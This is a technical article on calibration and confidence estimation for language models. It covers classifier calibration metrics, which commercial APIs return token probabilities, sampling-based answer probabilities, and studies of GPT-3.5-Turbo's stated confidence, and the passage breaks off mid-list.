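# Adapting classifier confidence estimators to language models that report only coarse confidence

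## Classifier confidence and the assumptions behind it

Confidence estimation methods give each answer from a machine learning model a confidence score, which expresses how likely the answer is to be correct. A hospital can use these scores to send doubtful X-ray readings to a radiologist. Researchers built most of these methods for discriminative models, or classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels and give each label a probability.

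A generative language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its possible answers are strings rather than a fixed list. Many people reach these models through a paid service that returns only the text. The only available confidence estimate may then be one the model writes itself, such as "80%" or "likely". GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, is the classic example. Whether classifier methods still work in this setting depends on which properties of a confidence score they rely on.

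### From logits to a probability

Take a classifier that sorts news stories into sport, politics and business. For each story it computes one raw number per label, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier picks sport, the label with the highest probability, and the usual confidence score is that probability, 0.66.

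Softmax alone does not ensure that 66% of such stories are about sport. The link between the probabilities and the true frequencies comes from training, which tries to minimize the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training examples, where $y$ is the correct label. This average is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. Large neural networks are still often overconfident, so a second set of methods is used to correct their probabilities after training.

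### Measuring a confidence score

A score can be good in two separate ways. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish relative confidence, which only has to place correct answers above wrong ones, from absolute confidence, whose numbers have to match real accuracy. The first property is ranking quality (papers call it discrimination). The second is calibration. Formally, a score is calibrated if

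$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

for every value $q$ that it takes: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are correct.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure of calibration. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

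A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same bins. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Some papers swap the axes, which puts overconfident models above the diagonal. ECE is overly sensitive to the choice of bins. Suppose that half of a model's answers carry a confidence of 0.9 and half carry 0.5, and that 70% of each half are correct. Putting each half in its own bin gives an ECE of 0.20, but putting all the answers in one bin gives zero, because the overconfidence in one half cancels the underconfidence in the other.

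The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take this number apart. Group the answers by their exact confidence value, so that $n_k$ answers share the value $p_k$ and have accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar{a}$ be the overall accuracy. Then

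$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, so higher is better. The last term depends only on how hard the questions were for the model.

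Two further measures look at ranking alone. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. Many papers omit the second term, including *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). Omitting it is harmless for a classifier, whose scores almost never tie, but changes the result substantially when many answers share a score.

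The selective accuracy area is a model's accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over every share of answers it could keep. If $\text{acc}(c)$ is the accuracy on the top share $c$ of answers ranked by confidence score, the area is $\int_0^1 \text{acc}(c)\,dc$. Papers call it AUC or AUARC. Unlike AUROC, it also rises with the model's overall accuracy, so comparing it across models with different accuracy can mislead.

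The measures can give completely different results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The table shows an example in which a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, with three ways of scoring the same answers. Each confidence value has its own bin, and tied answers are ordered at random.

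| Confidence given | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC | Selective accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 0.9 on 60 answers (54 correct), 0.4 on the other 40 (16 correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0.786 | 0.853 |
| 0.99 on the same 60, 0.8 on the same 40 | 0.214 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.219 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

The constant score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has no ranking quality, so nobody could use it to pick out a doubtful answer. The inflated scores in the bottom row separate good answers from bad ones exactly as well as those in the middle row, but they are so poorly calibrated that their Brier score is worse than the constant's. An ECE reported without a ranking measure is therefore not very informative.

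### Thresholds and recalibration

The simplest way to use a confidence score is to set a threshold. The system answers when the score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains or defers the question to a person or a stronger model. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and deferring carries a penalty of 0.3. If the system is calibrated, answering at confidence $p$ has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above 0.7. With the scores in the table's middle row, it answers 60 questions, makes 6 mistakes and defers 40, for a total penalty of 18. With the inflated scores, every answer clears 0.7, so the system defers nothing and makes 30 mistakes, for a total penalty of 30.

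An operator with labelled examples could notice this and move the threshold to 0.9, which brings the cost back to 18. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That holds when a person reads the confidence score directly, or when someone sets the threshold in advance from known costs. But an operator who can tune the threshold on labelled data, or who only wants to send the least confident tenth of answers for review, needs good ranking, which AUROC measures. Calibration is also easier to fix afterwards than ranking.

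Fixing it afterwards is the job of recalibration, which uses labelled examples to fit a map from raw scores to better calibrated ones and leaves the model itself alone. Classifiers have four standard methods:

- Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax, $p_k \propto e^{z_k/T}$, and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest average penalty $-\log p_y$ on the labelled examples. In the news example $T=2$ lowers the confidence in sport from 0.66 to 0.50.
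- Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for an older kind of classifier, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, to the raw score $s$.
- Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function $f$ that minimises $\sum_i (f(s_i)-y_i)^2$, so it can take any shape as long as a higher score never gets a lower probability.
- Histogram binning cuts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin.

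Temperature scaling never changes which label the classifier picks, and Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keeps the answers in the same order. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can merge neighbouring scores into one. The last three methods use only the score, so they cannot assign different confidences to two answers with the same score.

### Five assumptions

All of this depends on five facts about classifiers that papers on classifiers rarely state because they are so ordinary. All five can fail to hold for a model that writes text.

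A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so with three labels, three probabilities cover every possible answer. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{47}$ different strings of ten tokens. Different strings can also have the same meaning, as Geng and colleagues note, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" split the probability of one answer.

Classifier confidence estimators assume that the user can read a score for each label. Temperature scaling, for example, needs the logits of every label, including the rejected ones. But a company that sells access to a language model may return only the text, without the probabilities.

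A classifier's softmax scores vary continuously, and nearly every input gets its own value, so an operator can set a threshold wherever the consequences of errors require. A language model asked for its confidence tends to give one of a few round numbers, so the operator has to accept or reject large groups of tied answers together.

Classifier confidence estimators assume that training rewards accurate probabilities. The first stage of training a language model does so by applying the classifier's penalty to its predictions of the next token in ordinary text, but later stages reward whole replies that people like or that score well on tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise evidence that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, and that later training harms calibration even where it raises accuracy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4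 documents this effect. Most benchmark scoring rules make the problem worse by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention.

The score refers to one definite prediction. A classifier's 0.66 is the probability of "sport" and of nothing else. A language model assigns a probability to a particular string $y$ of $L$ tokens, given the prompt $x$:

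$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks with length whether or not the content is right. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $L$-th root, which returns 0.9 in both cases, but the result still reflects only the probability of the wording. If the reply is a paragraph with one wrong date, it is unclear which claim the number applies to, or what "correct" would mean for the whole paragraph. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard this as the open problem in measuring calibration on free text. The formulas for ECE and the Brier score apply unchanged once each answer has a confidence and a right-or-wrong label, but both inputs are hard to define for open-ended writing.

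### Which commercial models return token probabilities

Of the five, only the readable score is directly controlled by companies, and they have changed their practice several times. The score in question is the token score, which is confidence computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Providers return these probabilities as logarithms called "logprobs". For example, a logprob of −0.105 is a probability of 0.9.

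In mid-2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo returned the text of its reply and some metadata, such as token counts, but no token probabilities. Older OpenAI models such as davinci and curie had supplied them. OpenAI added logprobs to its chat interface in December 2023, though that month some developers still received an error when they requested them from particular versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Papers disagree about whether the model's probabilities are available, and their dates explain much of the disagreement, because experiments from summer 2023 and from 2024 could use the same model name but differ in whether they had access to token probabilities.

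The interface still shows only part of the distribution. According to *Chat*, OpenAI's current reference page for the interface, a token gets its true logprob only if it is among the 20 most likely at its position. Any other token gets −9999, a placeholder for "very unlikely". This is usually enough for a yes-or-no question, but it is less complete than a classifier's output, which includes a probability for every class.

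Much of this access has since disappeared with the spread of reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer observes that no reasoning model has supplied logprobs since o1-preview, the company's first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs setting from requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack the "none" option, so they give no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies that they can still return logprobs with reasoning switched off, though the guide does not explicitly confirm this.

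Google offered logprobs for a while, then withdrew them from its Gemini 3 models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Developers in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned logprobs and then stopped returning them. In 2026, the user J_Kvt asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* and was told that the change was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs for that user, but since September 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models on its Gemini API to people who had already used those models. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. Google's migration guide doesn't include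 logprobs among the settings that developers must remove, such as temperature, but it doesn't say that the new models return them either.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. The Chinese edition of its documentation for this compatibility layer, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field as always empty. The entry does not cover Anthropic's own interface.

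Models with downloadable weights are the exception, since anyone who runs one can read every logit. Customers of closed models cannot use published calibration figures in place of the missing numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reported calibration.

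### Coarse and fuzzy confidence

A user without access to token probabilities can still ask the model to state its confidence. This stated confidence, called verbalized or linguistic confidence, can differ considerably from the same model's token score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either can be well calibrated when the other is not. Stated confidence also has two defects of its own, which the literature often conflates.

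Coarse confidence takes only a few distinct values. Suppose a model answers a thousand questions and writes 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% after each. Each value has an exact meaning, and anyone can check it against the share of correct answers among those given that value. But hundreds of answers share each value, so the score can't be used to rank those answers.

Fuzzy confidence has a vague numerical meaning. When a model writes that an answer is "likely", one reader may take that to mean 60% and another 85%, and computing ECE requires first assigning the word a number. Fuzzy confidence is usually also coarse, because models use only a few such phrases.

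A confidence word such as "likely" is vague, and it doesn't distinguish between the answers it is applied to. These two defects need different fixes. A few hundred labelled examples might show that answers marked "likely" are correct 72% of the time, and replacing the word with 0.72 removes the vagueness. But those answers then all have the same score, and telling them apart requires information that the word doesn't contain.

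## Answer probability: sampling free text and grouping it by meaning

A classifier's confidence score is the probability of the label it picked. The closest thing a language model has is the probability of the string it wrote, $p(y \mid x)$, or the length-normalized form $p(y \mid x)^{1/L}$, where $L$ is the number of tokens. Neither number is the probability of an answer. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and these (invented) figures are its probabilities of writing three correct replies:

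| Reply | Tokens | String probability | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 6 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Paris has a total probability of 0.81, which doesn't appear in the table. The string probabilities are too low because each covers a single wording. Length normalization gives the least likely wording the highest score, and its three values add up to 1.77, so they can't be probabilities of competing alternatives. The most likely string can even be a wrong answer. If the model spread the same 0.81 over 30 wordings at 0.027 each and wrote "Lyon" with probability 0.08, "Lyon" would be the most likely string.

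### Scores built from token probabilities

Early researchers mostly avoided this problem by giving the model a list of answers to choose from. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) took the early text generators T5, BART and GPT-2, computed the string probability of each candidate answer, and divided it by the sum over all the candidates. This turned the generator back into a classifier, so temperature scaling worked as usual, with the logarithms of the string probabilities in place of logits. In models that had already had extra training on question answering, temperature scaling lowered ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.090 to 0.064 for BART and from 0.123 to 0.067 for GPT-2.

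Wording affected an answer's probability even when the model chose from a fixed list of options. One question described a man who had practised for months for his driving test, and the correct option, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. Jiang and colleagues therefore paraphrased each option by translating it into German and back, and added up the probabilities of its paraphrases. This lowered the ECE of a version of T5 from 0.144 to 0.122 on a hard set of questions, and from 0.057 to 0.051 on easier ones. They left out questions with free-form answers because they had no good way to tell whether a paraphrase was correct.

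In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) applied token scores directly to free text. They tested five models with downloadable weights on three sets of mathematical word problems, averaging the token probabilities over either the final number alone or the whole reply, including the working. For every model and problem set, the better of their two whole-reply averages had a lower ECE than either score based on the final number. With Llama-3.1-8B on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the plain average over the whole reply had an ECE of 0.053, against 0.166 for the final number. The final number's probability is a poor guide to correctness because, once a model has written a faulty calculation, it gives the resulting wrong number a probability close to 1.

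The whole-reply average is less impressive than its ECE on GSM8K suggests. On GSMHard, a harder set, the same model's accuracy falls from 82% to 35% and the score's ECE rises to 0.457. An error that large suggests the score was too high throughout, in which case it still averaged about 0.81. It would then have barely changed when accuracy collapsed, and its good result on GSM8K would be largely because the model's accuracy there happened to be close to the score's usual value. The geometric mean, which is more sensitive to a single unlikely token, did better on GSMHard, but its ECE was still 0.320.

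### Adding up the wordings

The more thorough repair is to compute the 0.81. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, describe it in a general form. A function $B_x$ takes any reply $z$ to the question $x$ and returns an answer class, so that all three replies in the table map to "Paris". The probability of a class $k$ is the sum over every string that maps to it:

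$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence score. In the example, the prediction is Paris and the confidence score is 0.81. The generator now has a set of classes, a probability for each, and one prediction to mark right or wrong, so reliability diagrams and ECE apply to it as they do to a classifier.

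Nobody can list all the strings a model might write, so the sum has to be estimated. The user asks the same question $M$ times, maps each reply to a class and counts the replies in each class. This needs only the text of the replies, so it works with a service that returns no token probabilities.

The grouping function can also make mistakes. For mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final answer by pattern matching. For other questions, they had a second language model reduce each reply to a short answer and then judge which short answers meant the same thing. Putting "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" in different classes makes the confidence too low, and putting two different answers in one class makes it too high. Grouping is much easier for a name or a number than for a paragraph, and nearly all the evidence comes from questions with short answers.

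Users who do have token probabilities can weight the replies instead of counting them. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared seven ways to do this. One of them adds up the length-normalized probabilities of the sampled replies in each class $C$ and divides by the total over all classes:

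$$s(C) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

This partly double-counts probability, since likely strings already appear more often in the sample. No formula was best in every case, and plain counting was among the best, so a user without token probabilities loses little.

### Why next-token training might calibrate answers

Training doesn't use answer classes, so there is no obvious reason for the classes' probabilities to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that they should still be calibrated in a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, predicting the next token of ordinary text.

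The argument starts by supposing that the model is miscalibrated. Take all the questions on which the top class has probability $q$, and let $a$ be the share of them on which that class is correct. Now multiply the probability of every string in the top class by $e^t$ and rescale so that the total is one again. The average training penalty on these questions changes by

$$\Delta(t) = -a\,t + \log\left(1 - q + q\,e^{t}\right)$$

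At $t = 0$ the slope of this curve is $q - a$, the gap between confidence and accuracy. A small adjustment in the right direction therefore lowers the penalty unless the two are equal, in which case no adjustment helps because the curve is convex and already at its lowest point. With a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, the best adjustment lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the penalty by about 0.023 per question.

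Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's top answer class is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with $t$ free to depend on $q$, would lower the penalty. The theorem holds for any grouping function. By itself, it doesn't establish that real models are calibrated, because such an adjustment might still lower a real model's penalty.

The second step fills that gap by assuming that training has already found every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Błasiok and colleagues had earlier proved a related result that lends this assumption some support, but nobody has proved it for language models as companies train them. It is fairly plausible because it doesn't require training to find the best possible model.

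The remaining question is when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model can't reweight whole strings at once. It has to change the probability of each next token, beginning with the first. The reweighted probability of the token $z_i$ turns out to be

$$\tilde{p}(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[\,1 + (e^{t} - 1)\,g_i\,\bigr]$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that the reply will end in the top class, given the tokens up to and including $z_i$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can carry out this calculation if it has the values of $g_i$. That shows the adjustment is simple to express for a network that can foresee its own answer. It doesn't show that training would learn it.

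Of the three steps, one is fully proved, one is assumed, and one is proved only in a weaker form than the argument needs. Together they imply that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict, before writing its first token, how its replies would divide among the possible answers, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. The questions also have to resemble the training data, so the argument doesn't cover a test built from popular misconceptions.

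### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues checked this in more than 650 tests on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. For each question, they sampled 50 replies at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, in mathematics only, step-by-step working. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

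| Model | Phrase or sentence | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated in nearly every test | Poorly calibrated, underconfident |
| Post-trained for chat | Often overconfident | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

On competition mathematics, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.03 or less when it answered in a phrase or a sentence. In the other four combinations of model version and answer style, the error ranged from 0.15 to 0.95. Model size had no clear effect on the calibration of the base models. Those with fewer than a billion parameters got far fewer questions right, but their samples also disagreed more often, so they were still calibrated.

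Post-training procedures differ in their effect on calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised training on example conversations, and a version that had then gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). The supervised training uses the same next-token penalty as the base model's training, while DPO raises the probability of replies that people preferred relative to replies they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since only DPO abandons the penalty on which the proof depends.

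One family of models is thin evidence, and the pattern in a second family is less clear. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, measured the Brier score (lower is better) of sampled answer probabilities for three versions of Olmo-7B. It was 0.202 for the base model, 0.239 after instruction tuning and 0.268 after DPO. The supervised stage (instruction tuning) raised the score about as much as the preference stage (DPO). The Brier score also depends on how many questions each version got right, so the whole increase can't be attributed to worse calibration.

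Step-by-step answers get scores that are too low because scattered slips in some solutions reduce the share of samples that agree. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among 50 worked solutions is almost always right, but it may appear in only 60% of them. Its score is then 0.6, although its accuracy is close to 100%. The 0.6 is still accurate for a single reply, since a solution picked at random from those 50 would be correct about 60% of the time. A company that shows its users one sampled reply therefore needs a different number from one that shows them the majority answer.

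Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small trainable module to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained it to produce the model's final answers without the working. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the module reproduced its distribution of answers well, and was poorly calibrated where the module failed to, mostly on step-by-step answers.

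### Repairing the distribution after post-training

The good results for base models are of limited practical use because most people use post-trained models. Temperature scaling is one possible fix for post-trained models. Lamb and colleagues fitted a single temperature to the next-token probabilities of three instruction-tuned models, using questions with known answers, and then sampled at that temperature. This generally improved both calibration and ranking, and did better than two methods with many more parameters. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using the spread of answers across classes to separate right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.766 at temperature 1 and 0.853 at the fitted temperature. On SQuAD, where the model is given a passage containing the answer, the AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.780.

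Temperature scaling never changes the label a classifier chooses, but it can change the most probable answer when free text is grouped by meaning. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that express it. Raising the temperature of every token moves probability between strings, which can change the order of these sums. Fitting the temperature requires token probabilities, and applying it requires a service that accepts a temperature setting.

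Companies that train their own models can act earlier. Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that this reward is the same whether the wrong answers agree with each other or not, so a model can learn to repeat one wrong answer and look certain of it. They sampled eight replies per question and added a second reward for each reply:

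$$r = Q\,\hat{p} + (1-Q)(1-\hat{p})$$

Here $Q$ is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the other replies that agree with it. A correct reply earns more when more of the others agree with it, and a wrong reply earns more when fewer do. Averaged over four question sets, training with this extra reward lowered a Llama model's ECE from 0.173 to 0.108 and raised its AUROC from 0.747 to 0.834. The evidence that training on correctness alone harms calibration is weaker, since it raised the Llama model's ECE only to 0.186 and left ECE almost unchanged for a Qwen and a Mistral model. The extra reward also led to lower accuracy on the question set used for training, where the Llama model reached 27%, compared with 31% with the correctness reward alone.

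### Repeated samples as an ensemble

Classifier researchers have long used ensembles to get a similar signal. They train several copies of a network from different random starting points and average their predictions, so disagreement among the copies lowers the confidence. Training several large language models would cost far too much, so repeated samples from one model are used instead. These samples are weaker than an ensemble in one respect, because they all come from the same weights and differ only through chance in the choice of tokens. Sampling can show that a model's answers vary, but it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

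Monte Carlo dropout is closer to a real ensemble because it switches off random parts of the network on each pass, so each pass uses a slightly different model. Ma and colleagues kept each finished solution fixed and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the final number varied between passes. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the resulting score had an ECE of 0.152, compared with more than 0.6 for the token score of the final number. But the method requires access to the weights and about five passes per question, and Ma and colleagues had to choose the dropout rate separately for each model and problem set.

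With text alone, the usual score is agreement. If $a_i$ is the answer class of the $i$-th sample and $\hat{a}$ is the most common class, then

$$\text{Agree} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

The fraction of $M$ samples that give a particular answer has at most $M+1$ possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of $1/M$. For the most common answer, it has at most $M$, because at least one sample must give that answer. With ten samples, agreement is therefore about as coarse as a stated confidence that is always a multiple of 10%, and many easy questions tie at 1 because all ten samples match. How a study treats ties matters for sampling as it does for stated confidence.

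Agreement also has an error that a classifier's probability doesn't have, because it is an estimate from a few draws. If an answer's true probability is $p$, the standard error of its share of the samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $M = 10$, the standard error is 0.145, and the answer will appear in four to nine of the ten samples 96% of the time. If the answers to two questions have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, ten samples each will put them in the right order about 60% of the time, tie them 18% of the time and reverse them 22% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

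Picking the most common answer biases its estimated probability upward. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers. In ten samples, one will usually appear more often by chance, and the most common answer's share averages 0.62 rather than 0.50. With two samples, it averages 0.75. This may partly explain why Lamb and colleagues found that calibration improved with more samples, with most of the gain by about ten, while ranking hardly changed between 5 and 25.

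Temperature also affects agreement. At a temperature near zero, the model writes almost the same reply every time, so agreement is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Agreement figures from studies that used different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

### Sampling compared with stated confidence

Lyu and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons that includes GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used nine reasoning datasets, covering mathematics, questions with several steps, planning and family relationships, and drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4. Besides agreement, they tried two scores that use more of the sample. One is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. The other is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the samples are spread:

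$$\text{Ent} = 1 + \frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \log p_j$$

where $m$ is the number of different answers and $p_j$ is the share of each.

These scores can separate cases that have the same agreement. If one answer has 50% of the samples and a rival has 49%, agreement is 0.50 and the gap is 0.01. If the other half of the samples is scattered evenly over nine answers, agreement is still 0.50 but the gap is 0.44. Ten samples can form 42 different patterns of group sizes, and agreement records only the size of the largest group, so using the whole pattern gives a finer score without more samples. However, the entropy score is zero both for a five-five split and for ten different answers.

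The table gives Brier scores averaged over the datasets and over five styles of prompt.

| Model | Agreement | Top-two gap | Entropy | Stated phrase | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

Reporting 50% confidence on every question gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, regardless of accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stated confidence did worse than that, and all three sampling scores did better. The comparison used raw stated confidence, which recalibration might have improved. The tasks also required reasoning, so the result may not hold for factual questions. Other researchers have compared the model's sampled probabilities with its stated confidence on factual questions.

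For open models, Lyu and colleagues could also test the length-normalized string probability. Agreement, which compares answers instead of wordings, had much lower (better) Brier scores: 0.232 against 0.474 for LLaMA-7B, and 0.154 against 0.252 for LLaMA-70B. Much of this gain doesn't require 40 samples. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, three to five samples gave much more reliable scores than one, and the improvement mostly stopped after 15 to 20.

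They also found that asking larger models to explain their reasoning improved the Brier score, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step answers were poorly calibrated. These results are compatible because the Brier score improves with better ranking and accuracy as well as better calibration, and working through a problem raises accuracy. A model can therefore get a better Brier score while its reported probabilities move further from its true success rate.

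Sampling takes more compute with reasoning models, since each extra sample requires another long chain of working. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks. They asked each model to state a confidence from 1 to 100 with every answer, and averaged the figures from the samples that gave the majority answer. They also tried a combined score, half agreement and half this average. The table shows AUROC, averaged over the models and the tasks in each group.

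| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

On these averages, agreement among eight samples still ranked answers less well than stated confidence averaged over the same eight. Lyu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but they measured Brier scores, which also penalize stated confidence for being too high. Long reasoning may itself make agreement a weaker signal, because a model that considers and rejects several answers in one chain of reasoning is less likely to reach a different answer in the next. Del and colleagues found that agreement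 was a much weaker signal when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly.

The most useful result is that combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples beat either signal alone with eight, in all three groups of tasks. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so it sorts the answers into two large groups of ties, and stated confidence orders the answers within each group. The exact weighting of the two signals hardly mattered. Six more samples added 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere, but took four times the compute.

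There were some exceptions to these averages. With eight samples, agreement did better than stated confidence on law (0.668 against 0.594) and slightly better on physics and engineering. It also did better on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition (0.900 against 0.817), but that set has only 60 questions, so the uncertainty is wide.

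## GPT-3.5-Turbo's stated confidence on question-answering tests

In June 2023 GPT-3.5-Turbo returned no token probabilities, so its users had to either estimate an answer's probability by sampling or ask the model how sure it was. Sampling takes ten or more requests per question, while asking takes one and works with any service that returns text. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other chat models, and concluded that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Their results support that, but the advantage depends heavily on how the request is worded, and stated confidence is no better for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct.

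### Five ways to get a score

The test questions were 1,000 from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (school science questions), and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered in free text, and a language model then judged, in a separate request, whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. GPT-4 graded the TriviaQA answers because GPT-3.5-Turbo had often disagreed with a human grader on that test. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded its own answers on SciQ and TruthfulQA.

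They compared five kinds of score:

- For the answer probability, they asked each question ten times, grouped the replies by meaning and took the share of the most common answer. Twenty samples did not noticeably improve calibration.
- For the self-check, they showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. The score is the probability of "True", which they also had to estimate by sampling.
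- For the stated number, the model wrote its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in the same reply.
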